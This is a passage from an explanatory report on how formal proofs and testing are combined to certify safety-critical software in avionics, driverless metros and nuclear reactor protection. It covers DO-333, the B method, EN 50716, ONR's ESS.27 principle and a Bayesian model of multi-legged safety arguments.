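Joyce feared that without a good substitute for structural coverage, developers might have to do almost as much testing as before. The subgroup had also concluded that it was practical to establish coverage of a component by proof or by tests, but not by a mixture. Airbus has dealt with this by choosing proof or tests for each function separately. A configuration file records whether engineers have proved the function or tested it to the usual coverage standard, so that one method or the other covers every function.

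### Robustness proofs at Dassault

Dassault Aviation instead used proofs to try to show that the flight control software of its Falcon business jets would keep working when it received abnormal inputs. Dassault generates this software automatically from a graphical model, and the units it analysed average about 50,000 lines of C. The model contains a few hundred assertions that must always hold, such as limits on the numbers that a library function receives. A group at the company has experimented with proving these assertions since 2004.

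Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions. This technique tracks ranges of values through a program instead of single values. If *x* lies between −3 and 5, for example, its square lies between 0 and 25, so the program can't take the square root of a negative number when it next takes the root of that square. A cruder analysis might treat the two factors in *x* × *x* as unrelated numbers, get a range of −15 to 25, and raise a false alarm. Dassault proved the remaining assertions by deduction, using contracts and automatic theorem provers, much as Airbus does.

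Dassault had not been testing these assertions, although Moy and Ledinot present the proofs as a replacement for robustness testing. Its engineers considered such tests costly and inconclusive, and had argued by hand that no input could break the limits. The proofs therefore made a human analysis more reliable but did not remove any tests. Setting them up took about a month of one person's work, the same as the manual analysis took for each release, but the engineers could rerun them for later releases with little extra effort.

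### Why the tools need evidence too

If a developer drops tests because a proof tool reports success, a fault in the tool could leave a software fault undetected. DO-178 therefore requires developers to qualify such tools, which means producing evidence that they work as intended. Under DO-178B, Airbus qualified Caveat by running it on representative cases and checking the results, so the case for the proofs relied partly on tests of the tool.

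DO-178C and another supplement, DO-330, define five qualification levels for tools. Level 1, the strictest, applies to tools that could introduce an error into level A software, such as code generators. A proof tool can only fail to detect an error, so its requirements are lighter. The conversion table in EASA's guidance *AMC 20-115D* (2017) puts verification tools qualified under the old rules at level 4 or 5.

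Few developers of formal tools had been through this process, so NASA, with encouragement from the FAA, paid for a trial. Between 2014 and 2016, the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker (a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a model). *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) also examines a way to avoid qualifying the model checker. Kind 2 would produce a certificate recording its proof, and a separate program would check the certificate. Only that program would need to be qualified. This is appealing because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

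DO-330 also mentions using two dissimilar tools as one alternative to qualifying a tool. Pothon proposed a paper on how to justify this, but an industry forum on aviation software could not agree on it, and the proposal was withdrawn.

NASA also commissioned worked examples, because it expected applicants and authorities to need more guidance than DO-333 gave them. *Formal methods case studies for DO-333* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system. Model checking suits properties of such a system like the requirement that exactly one mode is active at any time. The examples show what evidence a developer could submit for particular objectives, but not what an authority would accept, because they were not a complete certification effort.

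### Use since 2011

Adoption of DO-333 was slow at first. Moy, who manages the SPARK product at AdaCore, wrote in 2017 that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He blamed the lack of consensus on how to apply it.

Two years later, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) reported much wider use at Airbus. The company had made its new process mandatory for all new avionics software it developed itself, and three projects with 3,315 C functions between them were using it. Engineers had proved 98.5% of these functions and tested the other 50 or so, including some whose data structures were too awkward for the prover. They also tested assembly code, which the proof tool does not handle. Only 75 functions needed a person to help finish a proof, although 336 needed a hand-written loop invariant, a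 statement that stays true each time a loop repeats.

The authority had accepted the plans for this work, which is a weaker endorsement than certifying the finished software. Airbus also found that programmers sometimes wrote the code before the contract. That could undermine the proof, because a contract based on existing code may repeat the code's mistakes.

The rules have changed little since then. In 2026 DO-178C was still the current version, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, and DO-333 was still the supplement for formal methods. American and European authorities both recognise these documents in 2017 guidance. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes them as an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. An applicant who chooses this route must follow it in all applicable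 respects.

EASA lets companies keep using formal methods they applied under DO-178B, but only if it evaluated and accepted the process on an earlier certified project. It also recommends that developers of level A and B software consider run-time protection, because relying on static analysis alone may not be appropriate. It adds that formal methods may improve the detection of run-time errors.

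Developers can also propose a different standard. A joint EASA and FAA task force published *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023), which covers software and electronic hardware. DO-178C does not fit learned components such as neural networks, because nobody writes low-level requirements for their individual parts.

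## Driverless metro lines in Paris and New York

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened on 15 October 1998 with trains that can run without a driver. The supplier, Matra Transport International, omitted unit tests and instead proved that the safety software met its specification, as Airbus later did for its flight software. New York's Flushing line automates its trains but keeps an operator on board. The engineering company ClearSy proved that, under a set of explicit assumptions, the line's control system as a whole prevents trains from colliding or derailing on a wrongly set switch.

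### Why the Paris operator wanted proofs

RATP, which runs the Paris Metro, had been disappointed with the testing of its first safety software, the SACEM train control system on the suburban line RER A. Pelhate (2001), in *B*, recalls that the specifications were ambiguous and that nobody could be sure the tests were sufficient. According to Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, trials on the line revealed unsafe behaviour after the validation tests had ended. Software experts then rewrote the specification formally and proved the program against it without a proof tool. They found about 20 errors in the design and code, and SACEM entered service a year late. RATP detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM's first 26 years of operation.

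One of those experts was Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method. In 1993 RATP funded the development of Atelier B, a set of tools for the method, and in 1995 it required Matra to use B for the software that protects trains on line 14.

### How the B method works

With the B method, engineers build a program and its proof together. They begin with an abstract machine, which describes the data, the properties that must always hold, and the operations, but not how a computer should carry them out. They then replace it step by step with more concrete versions, called refinements. The last version uses only simple instructions, which a tool translates into a programming language such as Ada. At every step, Atelier B generates proof obligations. Some require that each operation preserves the stated properties, and others require that the concrete version never does anything the abstract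 version forbids.

On line 14, computers beside the track divide the line into blocks and send each automatic train a target, a point it must not pass. A much simplified version of that function might look like this:

```
abstract machine
  data:       occupied, a set of blocks
  operation:  choose a target so that every block between
              the train and the target is free

refinement
  data:       occ, a table with TRUE or FALSE for each block
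  link:       occ(i) is TRUE exactly when block i is in occupied
  operation:  i = first block ahead of the train
              while i <= last block and occ(i) is FALSE
                  i = i + 1
              target = end of block i - 1
```

To prove the refinement, an engineer supplies the loop invariant that every block ahead of the train and before block *i* is free. This holds at the start because there are no such blocks, and each pass of the loop moves *i* past one more free block. When the loop stops, the target is at the end of block *i* − 1, so the way to it is clear. If the programmer had written "end of block *i*", the target could lie beyond an occupied block, and nobody could complete the proof.

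The safety software of line 14 had 1,150 components and 115,000 lines of B, from which tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada. Matra proved all 27,800 proof obligations, using Atelier B's automatic prover and an interactive prover that an engineer guides. Pelhate notes that the method applied only to sequential code that runs without interruption, so it did not cover real-time behaviour or the basic software it ran on.

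### What Matra and RATP still tested

At Matra, proofs replaced unit tests and tests of how the proved components fit together. Matra kept functional tests of the finished software. The development process Pelhate describes also includes integration tests between proved and unproved software.

RATP carried out its own second validation, deliberately using different methods from Matra's. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how RATP's engineers studied the specifications, listed the required safety properties and built a separate model of each safety function. The engineers ran more than 5,000 tests on the real equipment connected to a simulator, and checked the results against their models.

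This work led to 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety software, over three versions. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release. The results show that RATP had good reason to test the software even though it came with a complete set of proofs. They do not establish that any proof was wrong, because the anomaly count does not distinguish coding errors from mistakes in the requirements, and code proved to meet a mistaken requirement would still carry out the mistake.

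Matra had kept the program generic and put the facts about the line, such as the position of each switch and the length of each train, into data files. The proofs assumed that these files had certain properties, so the data needed separate checks. RATP wrote a tool that worked backwards from the files to the original description of the line and compared the two, which exposed "a great many errors".

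RATP was therefore the customer, the future operator and the main judge of Matra's evidence. The French accreditation body, COFRAC, accredited RATP's laboratory for this kind of validation in 1999, the year after the line opened, according to Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) reports that Siemens, which had taken over Matra's business, later reused the process for a shuttle at Roissy airport, again without unit tests.

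Bonvoisin writes that the line 14 software "has never needed any modification" since it entered service. This excellent record results from both the proofs and RATP's tests, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It is also too short to confirm the safety target, which for a head-on collision is usually less than one in a billion hours on railways. Even if the line had run day and night from 1998 to 2016 without a dangerous failure, it would have run for about 158,000 hours. By the arithmetic for failure-free tests, that supports a claim of less than one failure in 34,000 hours with 99% confidence, or one in 650,000 if each of the line's 19 trains is counted separately.

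### Proving that the system design is safe

The small program above relies on its table of occupied blocks being correct. If the control system has the wrong position for a train, the table may show an occupied block as free, and the proved program will send another train there. Bonvoisin considered safety-critical software at RATP "almost" mastered by 2016, but thought this was far from true of whole systems.

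ClearSy worked on this problem with the New York City Transit authority and Thales, the supplier of the Flushing line's new train control system. In *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013), its engineers explain how they turned "no collisions" into a statement they could prove. At every moment, each train must have a protection zone, a stretch of track with these properties:

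- The train is inside the zone, and its own brakes can keep it there if the zone stays the same.
- The zone contains no obstacles and no unlocked switches.
- No two zones overlap.

The condition about brakes matters because a train that stopped only by hitting something could also stay inside its zone. A computer-controlled train's zone ends at the movement limit the train has accepted. A manually controlled train's zone may extend past the next trip stop (a device that halts trains passing a red signal) by the greatest distance the train could overrun.

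The engineers then showed that every permitted change to the zones keeps them separate. Extending a zone is safe if the track ahead is free and no other zone includes it. Shortening a zone at the front is harder, because the train may already be moving too fast to stop within the new limit. So the system may reclaim the track only after the train has confirmed the new limit, or after the longest time or distance the train could need to stop.

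This argument relies on several smaller proofs, each with its own assumptions:

| What ClearSy proved | Some of the assumptions |
|---|---|
| A train is always within the stretch of track where its computer places it | The wheel sensors never slip undetected, and the map of position markers is correct |
| A train under computer control stops before its limit | The brakes deliver a guaranteed minimum force, and the recorded gradients are correct |
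| Track that the system treats as free is free | Track detectors never wrongly report a section as free, and no train is shorter than a stated minimum |
| Protection zones never overlap | The signalling equipment never moves a switch in a locked zone, and drivers follow procedures |

Sabatier and Burdy illustrate the value of precise assumptions with a simplified case. A controller cancels a train's route by turning a signal red. If a train is near, the equipment waits before unlocking the switches beyond the signal. Suppose it waits 60 seconds, and a driver who sees a red signal always stops within 30. A driver who is not yet in sight of the signal when it turns red will see it in time and stop before it. A driver already in sight of it will stop within 30 seconds, either before the signal or beyond it, where a detector will keep the switches locked. So no train should be on an unlocked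 route.

On a real track, however, the detector starts slightly beyond the signal, and the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it. If a train is standing between these two points when the controller cancels the route, the driver does not see the signal turn red and the detector does not register the train. After 60 seconds, the switches unlock in front of the train. The proof's logic was sound, but two of its assumptions were slightly false. The remedy is to start the detector very close to the signal.

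### The book of assumptions

ClearSy's main product was a "book of assumptions" in plain English. It defines each assumption, names the kind of expert who can confirm it (such as a specialist in wheel-rail contact), and explains how to derive tests for it. About half of the effort went into working with the system's designers to find the argument, a third into writing it in B and proving it, and the rest into documents and proofreading.

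Even an assumption that looks obvious can need an expert to judge it. The trains measure their speed partly from an axle that has brakes but no motor, and the proof assumes that this axle never turns faster than the train is moving. The assumption could fail if the train slowed sharply on a slippery rail, because a fast-turning axle could keep spinning for a moment. The engineers judged such cases unrealistic, but the assumption is stated in the book, so anyone who disagrees can challenge it.

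If a collision must be rarer than one in a billion hours, any assumption in the proof whose failure could cause one must fail at least as rarely. The proof does not give the probabilities of these failures, so engineers still had to analyse how equipment fails. ClearSy's proof also left out the signalling equipment's software code and relay circuits. It assumes that the computers follow their algorithms, which is roughly what Matra had proved for line 14.

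According to Atelier B (2013), the proof was "an element for the safety assessment" of the Flushing line, and Sabatier and Burdy place it alongside audits and failure analysis. ClearSy's *New York City Metro* (2020) reports that Battelle, the line's independent safety assessor, later chose ClearSy to work on the Culver line too. This suggests that Battelle found the proof useful, but not that it would have accepted the proof alone.

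RATP began a similar system-level proof for its own train control system in April 2016. Its longer-term aim, which Bonvoisin calls the "Grail", is to derive the requirements for each part from the safety of the whole system and then prove that the code meets them.

### What the European standard requires

CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, publishes the standard for railway software. EN 50128 dates from 2001, and EN 50716 replaced it in November 2023. National bodies had time to switch, and ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024) set 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing the old standard in Slovakia.

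The standard sorts safety software into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, makes these demands at SIL 3 and SIL 4:

| Stage | Formal proof | Running tests on the software |
|---|---|---|
| Individual components | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Integration of components | Not listed | Highly recommended |
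| Complete software | Not listed | Mandatory |

"Highly recommended" means that developers who leave out a method must justify an alternative, unless they use a combination of methods the standard approves. For components at these levels, the standard approves either formal proof or static analysis, each combined with testing and a measure of test coverage. Developers can therefore use a proof instead of static analysis, but they still have to test the component.

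Boulanger writes that, in practice, proof has replaced separate tests of components and of their integration, but developers still test the complete software. EN 50716 partly allows this, because a note lets developers reach the coverage target for components during later tests of the integrated software. One difficulty Boulanger lists in complying with the standard is showing that the proved properties are complete, which Airbus also found difficult.

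An independent assessor has to consider whether the developer applied each method to all of the software or only part of it, and can ask for more verification. So a partial proof can count, but the assessor has to know which parts of the software it covers. The standard recommends against artificial intelligence and machine learning at all four levels. A draft amendment, EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify this without changing the basic requirements.

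Developers can also comply without any formal proof. European procurement law prevented RATP from insisting on B, so its tenders accepted any method that the bidder could show to be equally capable of proof. Some suppliers used methods without proofs, and RATP responded by using a method called PERF to prove properties of the finished software. Bonvoisin reports that every time RATP used PERF, it found unsafe bugs that the validation had missed, in time to fix them before the software entered service. He does not give the number of bugs, and RATP is not a neutral judge, because it developed PERF and has promoted formal proof for decades. Still, RATP's experience with this tested software is consistent with what happened on line 14, where its own tests and reviews found problems in software after Matra's proofs.

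## Reactor protection software at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C

RATP required proofs of software for the Paris Metro because it was dissatisfied with testing, but it still tested the proved software. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, by contrast, the supplier wrote the reactor protection software by conventional methods, and the purchaser then arranged a mathematical analysis of the finished code. British inspectors also needed a figure for how often the software might fail, and engineers disagreed about whether the evidence gave enough confidence in it. The inspectors' approach has since become a general rule, which they have applied to the new reactors at Hinkley Point C.

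### Two protection systems

Sizewell B is the only operational pressurised water reactor in Britain and has generated electricity since February 1995 (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2025). Its protection systems compare measurements from the plant with safe limits. These measurements include the flow of neutrons and the alignment of the control rods (Wilson, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*). If a measurement crosses its limit, the system trips the reactor, which means dropping the control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction, and starts safety equipment such as emergency cooling. The automatic system has the main responsibility for the first 30 minutes after a fault, so that the operators have time to understand what has happened (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*).

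Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, describe two separate protection systems. The American company Westinghouse supplied the primary system, which uses computers and covers every fault the designers had to plan for. The secondary system has no computers and covers only the more likely faults, as a minister had told Parliament (Hansard, 1989). Each system has four channels and acts if any two of them call for action.

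Four channels give good protection against worn-out parts. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. The system fails to act only if at least three channels fail at once, and the chance of that is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. But all four channels of the primary system run identical copies of the software. If the program mishandles some combination of readings, all four copies are likely to mishandle it together, and the vote doesn't help.

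This is why Sizewell B needed a second system of a different kind. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, the two systems together had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. The typical split was one in 1,000 for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary, which combine to one in ten million only if the systems fail independently. The justification at Sizewell B relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, which was unlikely to share a design fault with the software.

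A second computer would have made that argument much weaker. Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes, especially in the difficult parts of a task. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield suggest a rule of thumb, based on experiments, that adding a different program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. So if one computer system failed once in 10,000 demands, backing it up with another would reduce failures to roughly one in 100,000 demands, a hundred times the rate allowed at Sizewell B.

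### The evidence for the primary software

In 1991 a minister told Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII) would not let the primary system's software operate until Nuclear Electric, which ran the station, had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard, the inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards. Hunns and Wainwright (1992), in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*, call the inspectorate's approach a "special case procedure". NII used it for equipment whose reliability nobody could establish in the usual way, and expected the operator to build a case from several lines of evidence.

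Westinghouse developed the software conventionally. Its programmers worked from a specification and wrote most of the code in PL/M-86, a language for Intel processors, under rules that banned error-prone practices. The program also checked itself as it ran, for example by confirming that inputs were within expected ranges.

Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, describes the mathematical analysis that followed, which used a set of tools called MALPAS. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (2020), analysts first translate the program into MALPAS's own intermediate language, by hand or automatically. The tools can then work out what the program computes along each possible path and compare this with a specification. Suppose a reactor must trip if either the pressure or the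 temperature is too high, and the programmer has written this:

```
trip = FALSE
if pressure >= pressure_limit         trip = TRUE
if temperature >= temperature_limit   trip = TRUE
else                                  trip = FALSE
```

There are four paths through the code:

| Pressure too high? | Temperature too high? | Specification | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No trip | No trip |
| Yes | No | Trip | **No trip** |
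| No | Yes | Trip | Trip |
| Yes | Yes | Trip | Trip |

The last line of the program cancels a trip that the pressure has already triggered, and the comparison reveals the error for every pressure above the limit. Airbus's unit proofs give the same kind of result, but Airbus engineers write each contract while designing the function, whereas the Sizewell B analysts had to work on code that wasn't designed with proof in mind.

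Westinghouse had made the software highly configurable so that other power stations could use it, which made the code harder to understand and analyse. Littlewood and his co-authors add that translating code for the analysis tools is slow and can introduce new errors. The tools were also designed for programs that do one thing at a time and handled simultaneous activities poorly, so timing and coordination between processors needed other evidence.

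The analysis covered the source code, but the reactor depends on the machine code stored in the computers' memory chips. Ward cites a method that two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, presented for showing that the two were equivalent. Their method addressed the gap that Airbus later closed by analysing its compiler's output. Because they checked the delivered program itself, nobody had to assume that the compiler was correct. British inspectors still expect a similar check for the most critical systems. For instance, an engineer can convert the machine code back into a readable form and prove it equivalent to the specification.

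Dynamic testing covered the computers and the software together. Engineers fed the system simulated signals and checked its responses. Each test took about five minutes on average.

Nuclear Electric put about as much effort into assessing the software as Westinghouse put into developing it. Littlewood and colleagues observe that this blurred a useful distinction between producing the legs of a safety case and examining them, which is normally all an independent assessor does. At Sizewell B the assessors used different techniques from the supplier and generated new evidence, which became a separate leg. This made the case more varied, but the purchaser was now producing part of the evidence for a station it wanted to open, which left the inspectorate as the main outside check.

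### The dispute over statistical testing

British practice did not allow operators to claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands for any system made of identical channels. NII set a stricter limit for software, judging in 1991 that it could be credited with a failure probability of about one in 10,000 if it fully satisfied the special case procedure. Inspectors did not think anyone could practicably demonstrate one in 100,000, partly because formal methods were not yet strong enough for industrial use. The final safety case for Sizewell B needed only one in 1,000 from the primary system.

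The assessors, including the inspectorate, agreed that the software met this figure, based on the quality of the development process, the analysis of the finished product and the dynamic tests. Other experts wanted statistical testing, in which engineers choose simulated demands at random, in the proportions expected in real use. They argued that such tests would justify more confidence in the figure of one in 1,000, but did not claim that the tests would justify a better figure.

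The inspectorate held that no analysis could predict the reliability of software, and that no method of measuring it by testing was well enough established to be conclusive. It therefore gave most weight to qualitative evidence. It could also ask how much the station's total risk would change if the software were less reliable than claimed, since other safety equipment might compensate.

The time needed to run the tests was a weak reason for leaving them out. By the formula for failure-free tests, claiming no more than one failure in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence requires 4,603 tests. At five minutes each, these would have taken 16 days running continuously, and the 46,050 tests needed to claim one in 10,000 would have taken about 160 days. Choosing realistic demands and building a reliable test oracle were harder problems. Dynamic tests that engineers had chosen to exercise particular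 functions could not simply count towards the 4,603, because they were not a random sample of real demands.

Littlewood chaired the official study group that reported on this dispute. Its members included a manager from Nuclear Electric, and a senior inspector attended as an observer. The group found no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. It recommended that regulators define what makes a safety case "adequate" and that the evidence normally include a measurement of software reliability. It considered proof valuable for eliminating coding errors, but did not believe anyone could credibly claim that even a fairly simple program was perfect, because the specification might be wrong.

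The group called the Sizewell B exercise very expensive, given the modest reliability it supported. Evidence can also be expensive to maintain. At Darlington in Canada, the operator could not get later changes to its protection software approved, because it was not feasible to show that they would do no harm.

Sizewell B's years of operation cannot settle the argument, because reactors rarely need their protection systems. Even if the primary system had responded correctly to ten real demands a year for 30 years, those 300 demands would support only the claim, with 99% confidence, that it fails at most about once in 65 demands.

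Later research strengthened the case for statistical testing. A group at the University of Bristol tried it on turret-control software that had already been through standard tests. The university's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* reports that statistical testing exposed all the faults the standard tests had found, and some new ones. This was a single trial, and the university was promoting its own work. But a senior nuclear inspector called the group's research a major reason the regulator now recommends the method.

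### The current rule

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over the inspectorate's role in 2011. Its safety principle ESS.27 covers computer-based safety systems, and its guide NS-TAST-GD-046 explains how inspectors should apply it. The principle has two parts. "Production excellence" means showing that the supplier developed the system well enough to avoid faults. "Independent confidence building" means that people outside the supplier's organisation search the finished system for faults and find none that matter.

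| Type of evidence | Production excellence | Independent confidence building |
|---|---|---|
| Development process | The supplier follows accepted standards and a modern quality system | Independent engineers check the design and production |
| Analysis of the code, including proof | The supplier analyses the software during verification | An independent team analyses the finished software, with a different tool |
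| Ordinary testing | Tests cover every function, before and after installation | An independent team assesses the whole test programme |
| Statistical testing | Possible if the supplier knows how the system will be used | The usual place for it |

In the first leg, people who did not specify or design the system must check it before installation, and others must devise the demonstration on site. ONR gives 12 months as an example of how long a complete reactor protection installation should run on site before active commissioning. Tests should execute every line of code at least once, and tests of the most critical software must also cover its branches and paths.

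The second leg applies only to the finished product, after the supplier has completed its own checks. For the most critical systems, a further independent expert must judge whether the chosen checks are adequate. The operator therefore cannot satisfy this leg by resubmitting the supplier's proofs. The operator can use the same general technique, but different people must apply it, preferably with a different method.

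ONR doesn't require a complete formal proof of the software. For the most critical systems it expects rigorous analysis of the source code, including checks for run-time errors, and a comparison of the machine code with the specification, which can count towards either leg. Proof has a more explicit role for the hardware. Anyone using a microprocessor must show either many years of use without design faults, or a rigorous formal proof of its design and comprehensive tests. The VIPER team had hoped to offer such a proof.

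ONR "highly recommends" statistical testing but does not treat it as sufficient. It wants the case for software to rest mainly on deterministic methods, such as analysis and good engineering, supported by test statistics. Each statistical test must start with the system in the same state, and its result must not depend on earlier tests. Statistical testing works only for systems that respond to demands, so it cannot establish the reliability of software that controls a reactor continuously.

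### Making up for weaknesses

Suppliers often cannot show that they met every requirement, particularly for products they developed years earlier. ONR then expects "compensating activities" aimed at the specific weakness. If the supplier kept poor records of its code reviews, for example, engineers might run a new static analysis. That analysis counts only towards the first leg, so the independent team still has to do its own, perhaps with another tool.

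More evidence in one leg can reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both must be sound, so a large set of proofs could not make up for a missing independent assessment.

If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. This is because each fault is evidence about the process that let it through, and so about the parts of the system where nobody has found a fault yet. By this standard, the 110 anomalies that RATP found in the software of line 14 would have raised questions about Matra's process as well as its code.

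### Limits on reliability claims

However good the evidence, ONR limits the reliability that an operator can claim. Without a case under ESS.27, the limit is about three failures in ten demands. With one, it depends on the system's safety class:

| Safety class | Claim usually acceptable at first | Best claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the most important | One failure in 10,000 demands | One in 10,000 |
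| 2 | One in 100 | One in 1,000 |
| 3 | One in 10 | One in 100 |

These figures require 95% to 99% confidence. Engineers who estimate a power station's total risk usually use best estimates instead, at 50% confidence. For a claim of one in 10,000, that reduces the failure-free tests needed from about 46,000 to about 7,000. Research for the Office for Nuclear Regulation included two workshops in 2022 and a review of 52 documents on estimating software reliability. The researchers concluded that no single method was accurate enough, so analysts might have to combine two or more.

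ONR still uses the limit of one in 10,000 that NII chose in 1991. It accepts that advances in software engineering could one day justify a better figure, but three decades of progress in formal methods have not yet changed the limit. Proof can help an operator reach the limit but cannot currently take a single computer system beyond it. ONR's guide was due for its next major review in December 2026.

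An operator who needs better protection than this should add a simple system without computers, as at Sizewell B. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. It may accept such a pair as a special case, but only after an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail together. When ONR assessed a more recent reactor design, it praised the hardwired protection system as up-to-date good practice. That system is class 1, while the design's main reactor protection system is class 2.

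### The UK EPR

EDF and AREVA, two French companies, asked the British regulator to assess their UK EPR reactor before anyone built it. Inspectors raised concerns about the overall arrangement of its control systems, including how much the design relied on computers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records the changes that answered them:

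- The companies reduced the reliability they claimed for the computer-based systems.
- They added a safety system without computers.
- They made the protection system's network links one-way, so that it could send data to less critical systems but not receive any from them.
- They added displays and manual controls of the highest safety class.

These changes reduced what the safety case required of the protection software and the number of ways other software could interfere with it, but none of them made the protection software itself more reliable. Formal proof of the original software would not have resolved the first two concerns, because ONR's limit on reliability claims would still have applied.

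The companies then had to revise the safety case before safety-related construction could begin. They had to show that the new system was different enough from the computers, and justify the reliability figures for each system alone and for all of them together. They also had to settle the scope of independent confidence building for the protection system, covering statistical testing, static analysis and compiler validation. Other demands concerned both small devices with embedded software, such as sensors, and a computer platform that was becoming obsolete.

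ONR accepted the companies' answers before they had completed the detailed design, so much of what it accepted was a plan for producing evidence. It listed the missing information as findings for inspectors to pursue as the project continued. ONR did not approve finished software, just as the authority did not when it accepted Airbus's plans for unit proof. Settling the plan early lets engineers design the software to suit the analysis, which the Sizewell B team could not do.

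### Hinkley Point C

EDF is building two UK EPR reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. In 2017 it planned to run 50,000 statistical tests on the final release of the protection software, according to the University of Bristol. If the software passes them all, the results will support a claim, with 99% confidence, that it fails less than once in about 10,900 demands, which just meets ONR's limit. Hitachi and Westinghouse made similar plans for the reactors they proposed for Britain. Statistical testing, which the experts had argued over at Sizewell B, has therefore become a normal part of such plans.

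In June 2020 the engineering company Atkins announced that it would independently assess the same software with MALPAS. Modern Power Systems reported that this would be the largest formal proof completed with MALPAS, which engineers had also used on protection software for the Temelín power station in the Czech Republic. Atkins planned to begin with a trial analysis to settle its methods. Neither Atkins nor EDF appears to have published results.

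MALPAS can check combinations of inputs too rare to appear in 50,000 tests, while the tests can expose faults in timing or hardware. Both could miss a mistake in the requirements if the people judging the test results also relied on those requirements.

In 2021 ONR agreed that the Hinkley Point C project could switch to Funbase, a tool that engineers use to turn the protection system's functional requirements into detailed logic. ONR inspected the tool's use in October 2022 (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2022). A proof that the code matches the detailed logic would not reveal an error that Funbase or its users had introduced into that logic.

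## A calculated example of how much a proof adds to failure-free testing

The plans for Hinkley Point C's protection software combine statistical tests with a mathematical analysis of the code. Two kinds of evidence should justify more confidence than one, but it is hard to say how much more. Littlewood and Wright calculated this for an invented safety system in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). In one of their examples, adding a proof to the tests removed almost two thirds of the remaining doubt. In others it made little difference, and in a few it increased doubt.

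Confidence here is the probability an assessor gives to a safety claim being true, and doubt is the probability of its being false. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, had already shown why more evidence of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose 4,603 failure-free tests leave a doubt of 1% about a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 demands, provided the tests are realistic. If the assessor also has a 1% doubt about whether they are realistic, the total could be almost 2%:

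0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0199

A million more tests would remove most of the first 1% but none of the second. A proof relies on different assumptions from the tests, so it may reduce the second 1%, unless both sets of assumptions tend to be wrong together.

### The variables and how they depend on each other

Littlewood and Wright's example is a system that must act on demand, like a reactor trip, and is claimed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The evidence is 4,602 tests without failure and a proof that the system meets its specification. On their own, the tests give 99% confidence in the claim if the assessor starts out considering every failure probability equally likely and trusts the test oracle completely.

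| Variable | Possible values | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Correct or wrong | None of the others |
| Test oracle | Correct or wrong | Specification |
| True probability of failure on demand | Anything from 0 to 1 | Specification |
| Proof result | Verified or not | Specification and true failure probability |
| Test result | No failures, or some | Oracle and true failure probability |

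Developers build the system from the specification, testers may derive the oracle from it, and the proof compares the system with it. The proof and the tests do not influence each other directly, but their results are related because both concern the same system and because a single misunderstanding can make both the specification and the oracle wrong. A sixth variable records the assessor's decision, which is to accept the claim if both results are good. This kind of model, which combines a diagram of dependencies with a probability for each variable, is called a Bayesian network.

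Four rules determine how likely a system is to pass:

- If the specification is correct, a perfect system (one that never fails) passes the proof with probability 1 − *α*, and an imperfect system passes with probability *ξ*.
- If the specification is wrong, every system passes the proof.
- If the oracle is correct, a system with failure probability *s* passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*.
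- If the oracle is wrong, every system passes the tests.

The rules for a wrong specification and a wrong oracle are deliberately pessimistic, since a faulty oracle would normally still catch some failures. They also keep the mathematics manageable. However, the model's assumption that the tests match the demands of real use is optimistic.

### A case to work by hand

In the simplest case, the proof is never wrong when the specification is correct, so *α* and *ξ* are both 0. The assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the specification is correct. A system built from a correct specification has a 50% chance of being perfect, and one built from a wrong specification has a 20% chance. Imperfect systems fail once in 1,000 demands on average, but some are much better than others. The chance that an imperfect system's probability of failure per demand exceeds *s* is (1 − *s*)^999, so about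 37% of them miss the target.

Imagine 10,000 systems that match these beliefs:

| Specification | System | Number | Pass the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
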